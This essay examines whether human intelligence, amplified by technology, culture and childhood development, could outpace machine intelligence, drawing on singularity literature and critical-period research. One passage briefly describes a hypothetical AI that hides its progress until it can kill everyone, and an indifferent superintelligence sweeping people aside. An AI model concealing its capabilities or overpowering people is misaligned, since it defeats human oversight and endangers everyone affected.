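# Could human intelligence outpace machine intelligence? Technology, human development and the singularity

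## What is being compared: human intelligence, machine intelligence and the singularity

The question of whether human intelligence could outpace machine intelligence compares what people can do intellectually with what computers can do, and both change. Most of the well-known writing on it concerns the technological singularity, a hypothesised period in which intelligence grows so fast that nobody can predict or steer the human future by present means. That writing usually treats human intelligence as fixed. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) starts with the simplest version, in which human intelligence is constant and machine intelligence rises linearly from a very low level until it passes through the narrow human range and exceeds it. A few writers reject the assumption that human intelligence is constant. Tony Prescott, a roboticist at the University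 of Sheffield, argued in 2013 that information technology makes people more intelligent as well.

Comparing human and machine intelligence requires first deciding what to measure. Computers surpassed people at arithmetic generations ago, but a person using a computer is also very good at arithmetic, and it is not obvious whether to count that person's ability as human or machine intelligence. The IQ score, the familiar measure of human intelligence, is of little help here because of how psychologists construct it.

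### What an IQ score measures

An intelligence test is a set of questions, or items, of graded difficulty. According to *Binet's Error*, a paper on the ideas behind Alfred Binet's early tests for French schoolchildren, psychologists measure an item's difficulty by the proportion of people who answer it correctly, so the test measures a person against other people.

The name "intelligence quotient" comes from a division. William Stern, a psychologist in Hamburg, divided a child's mental age (the age group whose average score the child matched) by the child's real age and multiplied the result by 100. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* gives the example of a six-year-old who scored like the average eight-year-old and therefore had an IQ of 133. The ratio doesn't work for adults, because average scores level off from adolescence while age keeps rising. If scores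 stopped rising at sixteen, a thirty-two-year-old with an average score would have an IQ of 50.

Test makers no longer do this division. They give the test to a large sample of people of each age, set the average at 100, and express everyone's distance from it in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. On the Wechsler scales one standard deviation is 15 points, so about 68% of people score between 85 and 115. Those figures come from *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients*, a review of IQ studies in people with a metabolic disorder, which gives 16 points for the Stanford–Binet test. Someone two standard deviations above average, ahead of about 98 people in 100, would therefore score 130 on the Wechsler scales and 132 on the Stanford–Binet, though both scores show the same rank among people of the same age.

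IQ scores rank people against one another and have no true zero. The psychologist Richard Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, contrasts IQ points with inches, litres and grams, where zero means none of the thing being measured. He finds that many of the reports that short courses of mental training raise intelligence confuse the two kinds of scale. Ten grams is twice five grams, but without a true zero it is meaningless to call someone with an IQ of 140 twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, a paper on the diagnosis of learning disabilities, describes the scores as at best ordinal, like finishing positions in a race, so the step from 90 to 100 need not represent the same difference in ability as the step from 130 to 140.

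This makes IQ a poor measure of whether people or machines are improving faster. If everyone's reasoning improved by the same amount, test makers would compute new averages and the mean IQ would be 100 again. The improvement would show only if people took an old test and examiners scored them against their grandparents' generation. Machines also have no age group to compare them with.

Developers measure machines with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, and a system's score is the share it solves. This score has a true zero, so it can meaningfully double, but it covers only the problems in the set. If a system goes from 40% to 80% on a set of mathematics questions, whether it is now twice as good at mathematics depends on how hard the extra questions were. Once it reaches 100%, the benchmark cannot measure further progress. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010),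 raises a more general difficulty. Many psychologists believe in a general intelligence because people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, but a correlation that holds among humans need not hold among artificial systems. A machine can be far better than any person at one task and very bad at another that people who are good at the first usually do well.

### Unaided, aided and collective intelligence

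Most people who try to multiply 4,739 by 8,216 in their heads will need several minutes and will probably get it wrong. This reflects their unaided ability, which is what they can do without devices at the moment of testing and what conventional IQ tests are meant to measure. Their aided ability is greater, since with a calculator they can get the answer, 38,935,624, in a few seconds. But the calculator changes nothing in their heads, so they lose the improvement if its battery dies.

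Collective intelligence is the problem-solving capacity of a group of people together with its shared knowledge and tools. In a research institute, for example, the staff rarely multiply numbers themselves. Some decide which numbers are worth multiplying, others write programs that do millions of such sums, and others look for mistakes, while the library preserves the results for future staff. The institute can produce a weather forecast that no individual could produce with a pocket calculator, even if none of its members is especially quick at sums.

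The gap between unaided and aided ability was already wide when the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) remarked in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. Nobody concluded that human intelligence had reached its maximum, since candidates take these tests without a workstation.

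Human groups have a weakness that machines may not share. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) pointed out that human committees have to communicate "via the slow medium of speech". He thought machines could link up so tightly that whether they counted as one machine or several would be a matter of definition.

The answer depends on which of these abilities is compared. Machines surpassed people at unaided multiplication long ago, and any human gain there has to come from upbringing, schooling or biology. Aided multiplication is an odd comparison because both sides have the calculator. Every improvement in the machine also improves the person using it, so the pair cannot fall behind the machine alone unless the person makes the results worse. The more important question is whether the person still contributes anything. The person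 contributes only the typing in multiplication, but a good deal more in the institute, where people choose the problem.

Writers also differ on whether people enhanced by technology count as human or machine intelligence. Chalmers sets the human baseline at current human standards, and stipulates that people with brain implants, or with what he calls technologically extended minds, count as artificial. Under that rule, a sufficiently brilliant person with a computer counts toward machine intelligence. Someone who shares Prescott's view would count the same person as human. Part of the disagreement over which intelligence will be ahead is therefore about classification, and no experiment will settle that part.

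### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" has also taken on several meanings. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge gave the term its modern use in a 1983 magazine article and spread it with his 1993 paper. In 2009 Sandberg listed nine meanings and noted that Vinge's paper mixes several of them. Most uses fall into three groups, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, separated in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He gave each group a modest "core" claim and a much bolder "strong" claim.

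*Accelerating change* is the view that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people who expect the next few decades to bring about as much change as the last few will guess too low. In its strong form, the view holds that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict the dates of particular inventions. Its best-known advocate, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, defined the singularity in 2005 as a future period of change so rapid and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed" (quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*). This definition does not require machines to surpass human intelligence.

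The second idea is a *limit to prediction*, which Yudkowsky credits to Vinge. Human brains have produced all technology so far, so once technology improves on human intelligence, the future becomes different in kind. The strong version claims that nobody can predict that future at all, just as nobody can know where Deep Blue (IBM's chess computer) will move without playing chess at its level. This claim seems too strong to me as stated.

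 A spectator who cannot guess a single one of the computer's moves can still predict, quite safely, that it will beat him.

An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology that raises intelligence, which then produces better technology. Yudkowsky compares the strong version to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, the process accelerates until it reaches physical limits. Chalmers considers this loop the core meaning of "singularity". Sandberg lists the literal mathematical meaning, in which progress reaches an infinite rate in finite time, but adds that few people, if any, find it plausible.

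Yudkowsky complained that people mix these ideas together. The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Anyone who extends Moore's law (the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) smoothly to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman minds, denies both that such minds would make the future unpredictable and that they would speed up progress.

If change is merely accelerating, people can stay ahead of machines throughout, as long as they accelerate too. An intelligence explosion would make this much harder, because those inside the loop of self-improvement pull ahead of those outside it.

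### Good's argument of 1965

The classic statement of the explosion is by Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an essay that opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His argument goes like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
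3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Sandberg and Chalmers both quote the passage without the proviso about docility. Vinge keeps it.

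A machine better than people at everything would, by definition, be better at design. The argument depends mainly on the further claim that the improvements continue, generation after generation. Chalmers calls the assumption behind this claim the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could be false. Suppose a 10% gain in one generation makes possible only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21% above its starting point, which would be impressive but far short of an explosion.

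The problem of scales also applies to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers concedes that if intelligence explodes on one measure, there will almost certainly be another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it does not. He therefore restates the argument without the word "intelligence". It depends only on some capacity that amplifies itself, such as the ability to write programs, and a correlation between that capacity and the things people care about. He thinks this correlation is more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

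In 1962 Good guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the dates, but his reasoning does not depend on them, or strictly on machines. If machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, he wrote in 1962, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in "specially bred men and women". He thought there was probably no such ceiling, but allowed that one might hold until the specially bred geniuses worked on it. Yudkowsky's illustration of the loop also starts with humans, who have brain–computer interfaces and use their improved minds to design the next generation of interfaces.

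More recent versions tend to leave humans out. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes feedback loops in which AI improves AI software, chip technology and chip production, but it does not describe human intelligence growing.

### Vinge's four routes

Vinge presented his 1993 paper at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He predicted the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also listed several ways in which it might happen:

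- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks which, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that one may reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvements to the human intellect.

Only the "awake" computers leave people out. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, in deliberate contrast to artificial intelligence, and thought it was very likely the easier route. He reasoned that the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, so building on ourselves should be easier than working out what we are and then building machines that are all of that. He suggested several projects: mixed teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, a "symbiosis" of the two in art (the psychologist J. C.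 R. Licklider had used that word for people and computers in 1960), and software to make groups more effective than their members. He wrote that the Internet was progressing fastest and might bring on the singularity before anything else did.

Vinge considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and its source secondary. A singularity in his sense therefore need not consist of machines overtaking people. If it came through interfaces or improved biology, the superhuman beings would be people, at least in part, and they would leave behind the people who lacked those enhancements.

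Chalmers accepts that enhanced brains could start an intelligence explosion but doubts that they could keep leading it. A biological core limits a system's speed, and the brain's architecture probably imposes other limits. He suspects that enhancement is at best a first stage, after which people either dispense with the biological core or design wholly new systems. This is a serious objection to any plan that relies on improving individual brains, but a weaker one to Vinge's networks, which gain from connecting many people and computers and don't need any single brain to run faster. Good's remark about committees still applies to these networks, though, because the people in them have to talk to each other.

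## The argument that human intelligence could stay ahead

Prescott's view of the human side of the race resembles Vinge's networks of people and computers. He presents it in *The AI Singularity and Runaway Human Intelligence* (2013), a three-page paper for a conference on robots and living systems. Prescott agrees with the pessimists that if human intelligence means the "raw brain power" of an average person, it has changed little in about 100,000 years, and natural selection is too slow to improve it any time soon. He also accepts that AI could plausibly surpass it in many respects in the foreseeable future and already has in some domains.

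Prescott would compare AI with the whole human population and everything people use to think with, rather than with one person deprived of tools. In a popular version of the argument for The Conversation, he points out that AI can itself span many machines. Humans have stored knowledge outside their heads since the Upper Palaeolithic, 10,000 to 50,000 years ago, and Prescott counts red ochre, papyrus, the abacus and the telephone among the ancestors of the computer.

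He calls this larger intelligence enhanced collective intelligence (ECI), and he thinks its runaway growth has already begun. Science and culture gave the world a larger, longer-lived and better-educated population, which then produced more science and culture. He sees no obvious limit to this process.

The last step uses Chalmers's shorthand, in which AI+ is a machine somewhat beyond human level and AI++ is one far beyond it. Prescott reasons that an advance in AI is also an advance for the culture that produced it, so "AI+ implies ECI+", and AI++ implies ECI++. He therefore thinks AI is unlikely to overtake humanity as a separate entity, and expects people and their technology to grow together into something partly biological and partly artificial.

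Prescott is a little unfair in saying that writers typically compare AI with an average human, since Good's definition, which he quotes, requires a machine to surpass anyone "however clever". *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) also asks whether machines must surpass the average person or the smartest person who ever lived. Prescott's main objection, to comparing AI with a single person, applies to both standards. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* makes the same objection, observing that no scientist, engineer or artist works alone.

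The point also affects Good's argument, because people design AI systems in large groups, using computers, and a machine that is only cleverer than any one of them cannot yet replace the group. That makes an intelligence explosion harder to start, though not as hard as Prescott's comparison suggests. Machines would have to outdo the people who design AI, who are a very small part of humanity, and could do so while still being worse than other people at jobs such as nursing and plumbing.

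### The developmental version

Childhood gets one sentence in Prescott's paper. He notes that people are born with immature and highly plastic nervous systems, and spend nearly two decades tuning their brains to the tools their culture offers. A stronger version of the argument builds on that sentence:

1. Human brains have changed little in tens of thousands of years.
2. Most of the growth in human ability since then has therefore come from culture.
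3. Information technology now makes culture grow and spread faster.
4. Children who grow up with this technology, while their brains are most plastic, will develop greater abilities than earlier generations did.
5. Those abilities will produce better technology, and the next children will grow up with that.

If all five are true, gains in human ability lead to further gains, much as gains in machine intelligence do in Good's argument. But people would stay ahead only if the human cycle also ran at least as fast as any cycle among machines, and each human cycle takes about as long as a child takes to grow up. The better technology at the end of the cycle also includes better AI.

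No prominent author seems to defend the whole chain of premises, or to base a forecast about the singularity on critical periods (windows in development outside which a given experience no longer has its normal effect). The Last Word on Nothing's *the youth singularity* (2025) comes close, light-heartedly raising the possibility that the "sponge-like toddler" will become the emblem of an age of rapid innovation. But each premise has serious supporters.

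**Brains have changed little.** Prescott is not alone in this view. *A Second Human Singularity?*, an Oxford Uehiro Centre post on a practical ethics blog, reports that several researchers think our brains have stayed biologically the same for the past 60,000 to 70,000 years. The archaeologist Anders Högberg (2025), in *Becoming human in the age of AI*, attacks the idea of a fixed "Stone Age brain". He cites Marlize Lombard's work on attention, which suggests that the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain, developed strongly from around 160,000 years ago and reached its modern range by about 100,000 years ago. This is good evidence that the brain changed after our species appeared, but the change ends at roughly the date Prescott gives, so it hardly counts against him. Högberg's other evidence concerns plasticity, including chemical changes that affect how genes work and that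 parents may pass on. Plasticity lets the same kind of brain develop differently in different surroundings, which the argument about children requires.

The philosopher Neil Levy (2016) argues at length in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* that human abilities come mostly from culture. In 1846, two well-equipped British ships under Sir John Franklin became stuck in the ice at King William Island in the Arctic, a place the local Netsilik Inuit consider rich in resources. Everyone on the expedition died. Some fifty years later, Roald Amundsen spent two winters there and survived because the Netsilik taught him how. Franklin's men presumably had brains as good as anyone's, but they lacked the knowledge of caribou skins and snow houses that had accumulated over generations, which no individual could have worked out in time.

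Levy also describes an experiment in which adults showed children and chimpanzees how to pull in sweets with a rake held tines down, so that many sweets slipped through. The chimpanzees turned the rake over and did better, while the children copied what they had seen. Levy takes this as a sign that humans evolved to rely on imitation, which looks stupid here but lets people acquire techniques they don't understand.

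The main rival view is that human achievement comes from big, clever brains. In *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, Stewart-Williams cites Yudkowsky for this view and counters that people went from Stone Age to Space Age technology in under ten thousand years, while chimpanzees went on fishing for termites with twigs. If human brains barely changed in that time, they can't explain this progress, though they may still explain why chimpanzees made no similar progress.

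**Information technology speeds culture up.** Levy thinks the internet lets people copy one another's innovations quickly enough to keep up with a fast-changing world, just as writing let them store more than they could remember. *From savannas to blue phase LCD screens* (2023) compares people on the web, each with a pocket computer and almost instant access to accumulated knowledge, to neurons in a "world brain". It is easy to show that people have this access, but harder to show that they learn or discover more because of it.

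**Children will develop greater abilities.** The supporters mostly make the weaker claim that technology and environment change children. According to Big Think, the psychologist Alison Gopnik considers it normal for each generation's technology to change its children, and even thinks this is what sets humans apart. Scientific American's *Your iBrain* claims that the brain networks of young "digital natives" differ dramatically from those of people who first used computers as adults. Scientific American's *Genius across Cultures and the "Google Brain"* adds that there are critical windows in which the environment can affect different mental functions. But a different brain is not necessarily more able, and both good and bad experiences may affect a child during a critical window.

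The Inquirer newspaper column *Teens’ brains, technology amid the pandemic* makes the bold form of the claim, that millions of teenagers with gadgets probably, or at least apparently, have cognitive potential on a par with that of rare polymaths before computers. This seems to confuse aided with unaided ability. A teenager with a phone can look up most of what Leibniz knew, but that doesn't give the teenager Leibniz's ability.

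**Greater abilities produce better technology.** *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes a two-way relation in which technology helps produce knowledge and new knowledge drives technology. Few people would dispute this, but the strength of the effect is an open question, since this loop could fade out just as Good's could.

### Engelbart's bootstrapping

The idea that people might improve themselves in a loop is slightly older than Good's 1965 essay. Douglas Engelbart (1962), an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute whose group later developed the computer mouse, proposed a research programme to make people better at solving complex problems. He wanted to start with computer programmers. One of his nine reasons was that the researchers would have to write programs themselves, so they would be making tools "for a class to which they themselves belong" and anything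 they invented would speed up their own work.

In 1962, Engelbart proposed letting four to six energetic people work on getting better at whatever kind of programming their own research required. They would first build quick, rough tools that would help them build better ones, a feature he called "regenerative". If no gains were obvious after a year or so, it would be time for a more scientific approach. In a later account of his work, he called his strategy "bootstrapping" and stressed that tools and human skills, knowledge and procedures have to evolve together. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* uses the same word for the 1962 report's approach.

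Engelbart's loop is much faster than one that depends on children, because his researchers are already adults and can complete a cycle in months. He expected the greatest gains in teams. In his report, an imaginary future user named Joe estimates that three people working together with the system are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without it. Engelbart hoped for a gain of this size, but nobody had measured it.

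Engelbart's loop amplifies people for as long as they remain better than the computer at the important parts, but nothing in the loop guarantees that they will. There is a hint of this problem in the story's computer, which Joe's colleagues call "the Clerk". It is still much less intelligent than any human assistant they would hire, but it checks their arguments for inconsistencies, and in one procedure it asks the questions while Joe answers them.

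### Organic and second singularities

The closest published match to the developmental argument is *Life Before Earth*, by the biologists Alexei Sharov and Richard Gordon (2013). Most of the paper is about the origin of life. They plot the amount of functional DNA in different groups of organisms against when each group arose, find that it doubled about every 376 million years, and extend the line backwards to conclude that life is older than the Earth. They also suggest that scientists might use genetic manipulation, growth factors and hormones during brain development to increase the number of neurons and their connections, and so bring about an "organic singularity" before the technological one. They expect brain–computer interfaces to work better if people receive them early in life, while the brain can still adjust to the device.

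So Sharov and Gordon do link early development to a singularity, but by altering the brain itself, not by giving ordinary children ordinary computers. They offer this only as a possibility. They forecast that the "functional complexity" of civilisation will keep doubling roughly every 20 years, a rate they infer from scientific publications, which doubled every 15 years between 1900 and 1960, and patents, which double about every 25. They see no sign of machines replacing people.

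I put little weight on this forecast. Sharov and Gordon reach it by measuring complexity first in DNA, then in brain size, then in the number of Chinese characters, and finally in papers and patents, and it is far from clear that these all measure the same thing. Publication counts are also a poor measure of their authors' ability. Sharov and Gordon argue that technology cannot compete because humans control the resources and "would not allow technical agents to take over", but this assumes what is in dispute.

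The Oxford Uehiro Centre's post describes a different feedback loop in humans. On the account it reports, our ancestors became far better at teaching and learning once they recognised that others have minds and had better working memory. Culture followed, and the post suggests we might call this the first human singularity. Drugs that improve memory or concentration could start a second if they led to modest insights that made further improvements possible. However, one past success does not show how often a small mental improvement leads to a large cultural one.

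### If AI counts as part of the human side

All these arguments depend on what counts as human intelligence. Prescott includes AI, which makes his conclusion almost impossible to deny, for the same reason that a person with a calculator can hardly fall behind the calculator. "AI++ implies ECI++" would be true even if people contributed nothing.

Suppose people contribute 99 units of intellectual work a year and machines contribute 1, and that the machines' contribution doubles every year while the human one stays the same. After ten years machines contribute 1,024 units out of 1,123, and the human share has fallen from 99% to about 9%. The collective of people and machines has stayed ahead of the machines alone throughout, but most people would say that the machines had overtaken people.

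Prescott's best reply is that human and machine contributions don't simply add up. He thinks people and machines complement each other, like partners in a natural symbiosis (a close, lasting association between different kinds of organism). If their contributions multiply, doubling the human part doubles the result however good the machines become, and removing it reduces the result to zero. In The Conversation, he supports this with the example of the robots at the 2013 RoboCup football tournament, which could pass a ball but had far less awareness and dexterity than humans. He wrote that machines would need people to interpret the world for them for a long time, and that there was no real economic incentive to replace that part of human intelligence.

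This means the argument is no longer true by definition and could turn out to be wrong. The remark about incentives is its weakest part. Employers pay people to do what people do well, so they could save wages by using machines for that work, which is an incentive to build them. The clumsiness of robots in 2013 is also evidence only that machines had not caught up by then.

Even if people remain useful, they may not share in the gains. An AI system that a company or an army keeps to itself makes that organization more capable, but makes other people more capable only if some of the benefit reaches them. Prescott considers a split between AI and humanity, but he has in mind a "sneaky and malevolent" machine that hides its progress until it can kill everyone. He thinks this scenario wrongly attributes human tribalism to machines. But the fear that Levy attributes to Yudkowsky and the philosopher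 Nick Bostrom does not depend on tribalism, because a very capable machine that was merely indifferent to people could sweep them aside while doing something else.

### If AI counts as a rival

If AI is not counted as part of human intelligence, humans and machines can again be compared as rivals, but humans may have no advantage that machines cannot share. If culture made humans successful, machines can have culture too, as Levy readily admits. In 2016 he imagined that an AI could learn human know-how from digitised journals, newspapers and novels, and developers now train language models on that sort of material. A child needs nearly two decades to absorb a fraction of it, and the next child has to start again, whereas developers can copy a trained model.

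Prescott's point about collective intelligence could also apply to machines, which might form collectives of their own. According to a summary by the blogger brandonwie, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* argues that past leaps in intelligence came from new ways for many minds to coordinate, and that the next will resemble a city of specialised AI agents.

Levy argues that machines could not learn existing human knowledge just once, because it goes out of date as the world changes. They would have to keep taking part in culture. They would also benefit from disagreement. People are much better at finding faults in other people's theories than in their own, so a group with varied opinions can reason better than its members do alone. Machines that all thought alike would lose this advantage, and Levy thinks using the diversity humans already provide may be more efficient for them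 than simulating it. Levy also argues that people could adopt what the machines discover, since inventions spread even between hostile groups.

These answers give machines a reason to keep people around and in good condition for thinking, but they do not show that people would stay ahead. A company may value an outside adviser because she sees things differently, even if she is far less capable than the company. Levy does not claim to have a decisive argument. He concedes that AIs might exceed present human abilities and learn to simulate diversity, and that their inventions might harm people more than help them.

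I think a better reply comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes him as saying that our environment, not our brain, is currently the bottleneck to our intelligence. If that is right, a cleverer machine would soon run into the same bottleneck, because it would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for someone to build the equipment. This could slow an intelligence explosion considerably. But it slows people too, so it gives them more time without keeping them ahead.

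### Which premises are empirical

All five premises of the developmental version are empirical, though they require different kinds of evidence. Fossils and DNA can show how much the brain has changed. Comparing people with similar brains and different traditions, as Levy does, can show what culture adds. Researchers can measure how quickly discoveries spread and whether more capable people build better tools. Experiments can test whether people still add anything to what AI can do alone, although whether to count AI as human intelligence is a matter of definition.

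The premise about children is the most doubtful. Severe deprivation early in life can do lasting harm, but that doesn't mean extra stimulation lifts a healthy child above the normal range. Average IQ scores rose from one generation to the next during the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), which shows that measured ability can change faster than genes do, but much of that rise came before home computers. A direct test would compare the unaided abilities of otherwise similar children who grew up with and without digital technology, but few children in rich countries now grow up without it.

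## Critical periods: what early experience makes possible and what it cannot add

Research on critical periods suggests that missing an experience in the first few years can damage an ability for life. It does not follow that a richer experience in those years would permanently improve the ability, but much of the appeal of the idea that children who grow up with computers will become more capable adults comes from this inference.

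Researchers distinguish critical periods from sensitive periods. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* defines a critical period as one in which missing or extremely poor input leads to the permanent loss of a function. In a sensitive period, experience has a stronger effect than at other ages, but later experience still has an effect, so a child who misses out can catch up at least partly.

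### How a window opens and closes

In the 1960s the Harvard neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye of young kittens shut for weeks or months, then recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that first processes what the eyes see. In a normal cat, most of these neurons respond to both eyes. In the experimental kittens, nearly all of them responded only to the eye that had stayed open. The eye that had been shut was largely healthy, but the kittens behaved as if they were blind in it. Adult cats suffered no such loss, even when an eye stayed shut for much longer.

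When Hubel and Wiesel closed both eyes, many neurons still responded, so disuse alone could not explain the loss caused by closing one eye. *Otx2-PNN Interaction to Regulate Cortical Plasticity* describes the process as a competition between the inputs from the two eyes, which begins when they first converge on the same neurons. If one eye is closed, the open eye takes over almost all the connections. It gains neurons only because the closed eye loses them, so the animal is worse off overall.

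Something similar happens in children with a squint or a cataract in one eye. *Autism*, a review of whether autism is a disorder of critical periods, notes that abnormal input to one eye in infancy permanently reduces that eye's sharpness of vision unless doctors correct the problem during childhood. The same disturbance in an adult does much milder damage, or none.

The window opens some time after birth. In mice it runs from about the twentieth day of life to the thirty-second, and it opens only once inhibitory neurons called parvalbumin cells have matured. These cells dampen the activity of their neighbours by releasing a chemical called GABA. They also set off the rewiring when they react to an imbalance between the eyes.

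*Glial regulation of critical period plasticity* reports that benzodiazepines (sedatives that strengthen the effect of GABA) can open the critical period early, and that deleting a gene that mice need to make GABA can delay it indefinitely. Giving benzodiazepines to mice without the gene restored plasticity, according to *Regulation of the E/I-balance by the neural matrisome*. So the timing depends on the state of the circuit as well as on the animal's age.

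The brain also actively closes the window. *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity* lists several molecular "brakes" that limit rewiring in adults. The best known are perineuronal nets, a mesh of proteins and sugars that forms around the parvalbumin cells. Others include signals from myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, and a protein called Lynx1 that affects the balance between excitation and inhibition. If researchers dissolve the nets in adult rodents with an enzyme, closing one eye shifts the cortex's responses towards the open eye, as it does in young animals.

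*An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation* describes separate critical periods for the senses, vocal behaviour, cognitive functions and emotional traits, and suggests that language may depend on the earlier periods aligning properly. So intelligence probably has no single critical period, and we should not expect the timetable for vision in kittens to apply to reasoning in children.

### Experience that every brain expects

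In 1987 the psychologist William Greenough and his colleagues drew a distinction that explains why vision is a poor model for computers. Some experience is *expectant*, meaning that almost every member of the species has always had it, so the brain can develop in a way that relies on it. Examples include light and patterns and, for human infants, speech and caregivers. Other experience is *dependent* on the individual's life, and the brain stores whatever that person happens to learn. One child may learn to herd goats, for example, while another learns to play chess.

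Critical periods mostly concern expectant experience, since evolution could tie development to an event only if the event reliably happened. Brains did not evolve to expect tablets, so whatever a child learns from one is dependent experience, which continues to shape the brain in adulthood. *The distinctiveness of human aging I* (Dannefer, Kelley and Okunade, 2026) describes how this happens in London taxi drivers, who have to memorise about 25,000 streets. Adult trainees who passed the examination had gained grey matter in the posterior hippocampus, a region important for memory, while trainees who failed and adults who never trained showed no such increase.

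The division has exceptions. Musical notes are a cultural invention, but people who can name a note without hearing another for comparison nearly always began music lessons early. People who start learning a language late also tend to have a foreign accent. A new technology could conceivably make use of an existing critical period in the same way. But the child would gain a particular skill, and a skill like perfect pitch doesn't make people better at designing computers.

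Greenough is also well known for finding that rats that lived with companions and toys in a large cage developed more connections per neuron in the visual cortex than rats that lived alone in bare cages. A bare cage is a very poor environment for a rat, and even a large cage with toys is less stimulating than a barn, so the result is better evidence that deprivation is harmful than that enrichment would benefit rats with normal lives.

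### Children from Romanian institutions

Researchers cannot ethically deprive children to study the effects. Romania, however, put very large numbers of children into institutions under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and continued to do so for more than a decade after his fall in 1989. One long study has followed children who entered the institutions during his rule, and another has followed children born about ten years later.

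The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, a randomised trial of foster care, began in 2001 with 136 children from the city's six institutions for young abandoned children. The researchers drew numbers from a hat to assign half the children to foster care and half to care as usual. Bucharest had almost no foster care at the time, so they recruited and paid 56 foster families. The children placed in foster care were on average just under two years old when they moved.

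At four and a half, the children assigned to foster care averaged an IQ of 81, and those assigned to care as usual averaged 73. Children from the same city who had always lived with their families averaged 109. By then only 20 of the 68 children assigned to care as usual were still in an institution, since the authorities had moved many of the others to families. The researchers analyzed every child as part of the group they were first assigned to, which preserves the random assignment but probably makes foster care look less effective than it was.

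The difference lasted. Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, tested the participants again at eighteen:

| Group at age 18 | Average IQ |
|---|---|
| Care as usual | 64.7 |
| Foster care | 73.5 |
| Never in an institution | 94.8 |

They estimate the effect at 9 points, but with only 95 people in the two randomised groups, anything from about 1 to 17 points would be compatible with the data. The gains were clearest in verbal comprehension and processing speed. The researchers gave everyone a test designed for children, because some participants would have scored too low for an adult test to measure. The scores are therefore not ordinary IQs, and the comparison between groups is more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

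Foster care closed a little under a third of the gap between the institutional group and the children who had always lived with their families. Only that 9-point difference comes from random assignment. The rest of the gap may not all be due to the institutions, because the abandoned children weighed less at birth and their mothers may have had worse food and medical care during pregnancy.

At three and a half, children who had moved to foster care before the age of eighteen months scored 94 on average, and those who had moved after thirty months scored 80, which looks like a sensitive period. By four and a half the pattern was less clear, and children who had moved between eighteen months and two years did slightly better than those who had moved earlier. At eighteen, each month of delay went with a loss of about 0.8 points, a result of borderline statistical significance. Children were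 chosen for foster care at random, by a draw from a hat, but their age at the move was not randomized.

Humphreys and colleagues report that participants who stayed with the same family throughout childhood had the largest lasting gains. This could mean that later care also matters, or that foster families were more likely to give up on children with lower IQs. In a further analysis of nearly two decades of data, which Somers summarised for Vanderbilt University, the benefits remained stable into adolescence and were largest for IQ and attachment problems.

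The foster parents had no special programme for raising intelligence and gave the children roughly what most children get at home. Better care and each child's secure attachment to one adult seemed to explain much of the IQ gain, although the researchers could not rule out food or schooling.

### The children adopted in Britain

After Ceaușescu's fall, British families adopted many children from the same kind of institution. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 of them and 52 children adopted within Britain who had not suffered deprivation. *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) reports how they were doing at ages 22 to 25.

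Those who had spent less than six months in an institution were much like the British adoptees. Those who had spent longer had persistently high rates of autistic symptoms, inattention and overfamiliarity with strangers, although about a fifth had none of the problems measured at any age. At six and eleven, the longer-stay group was also far more likely than the British adoptees to have an IQ below 80, but in adulthood there was no detectable difference, a recovery that should not be possible if the critical period were strict.

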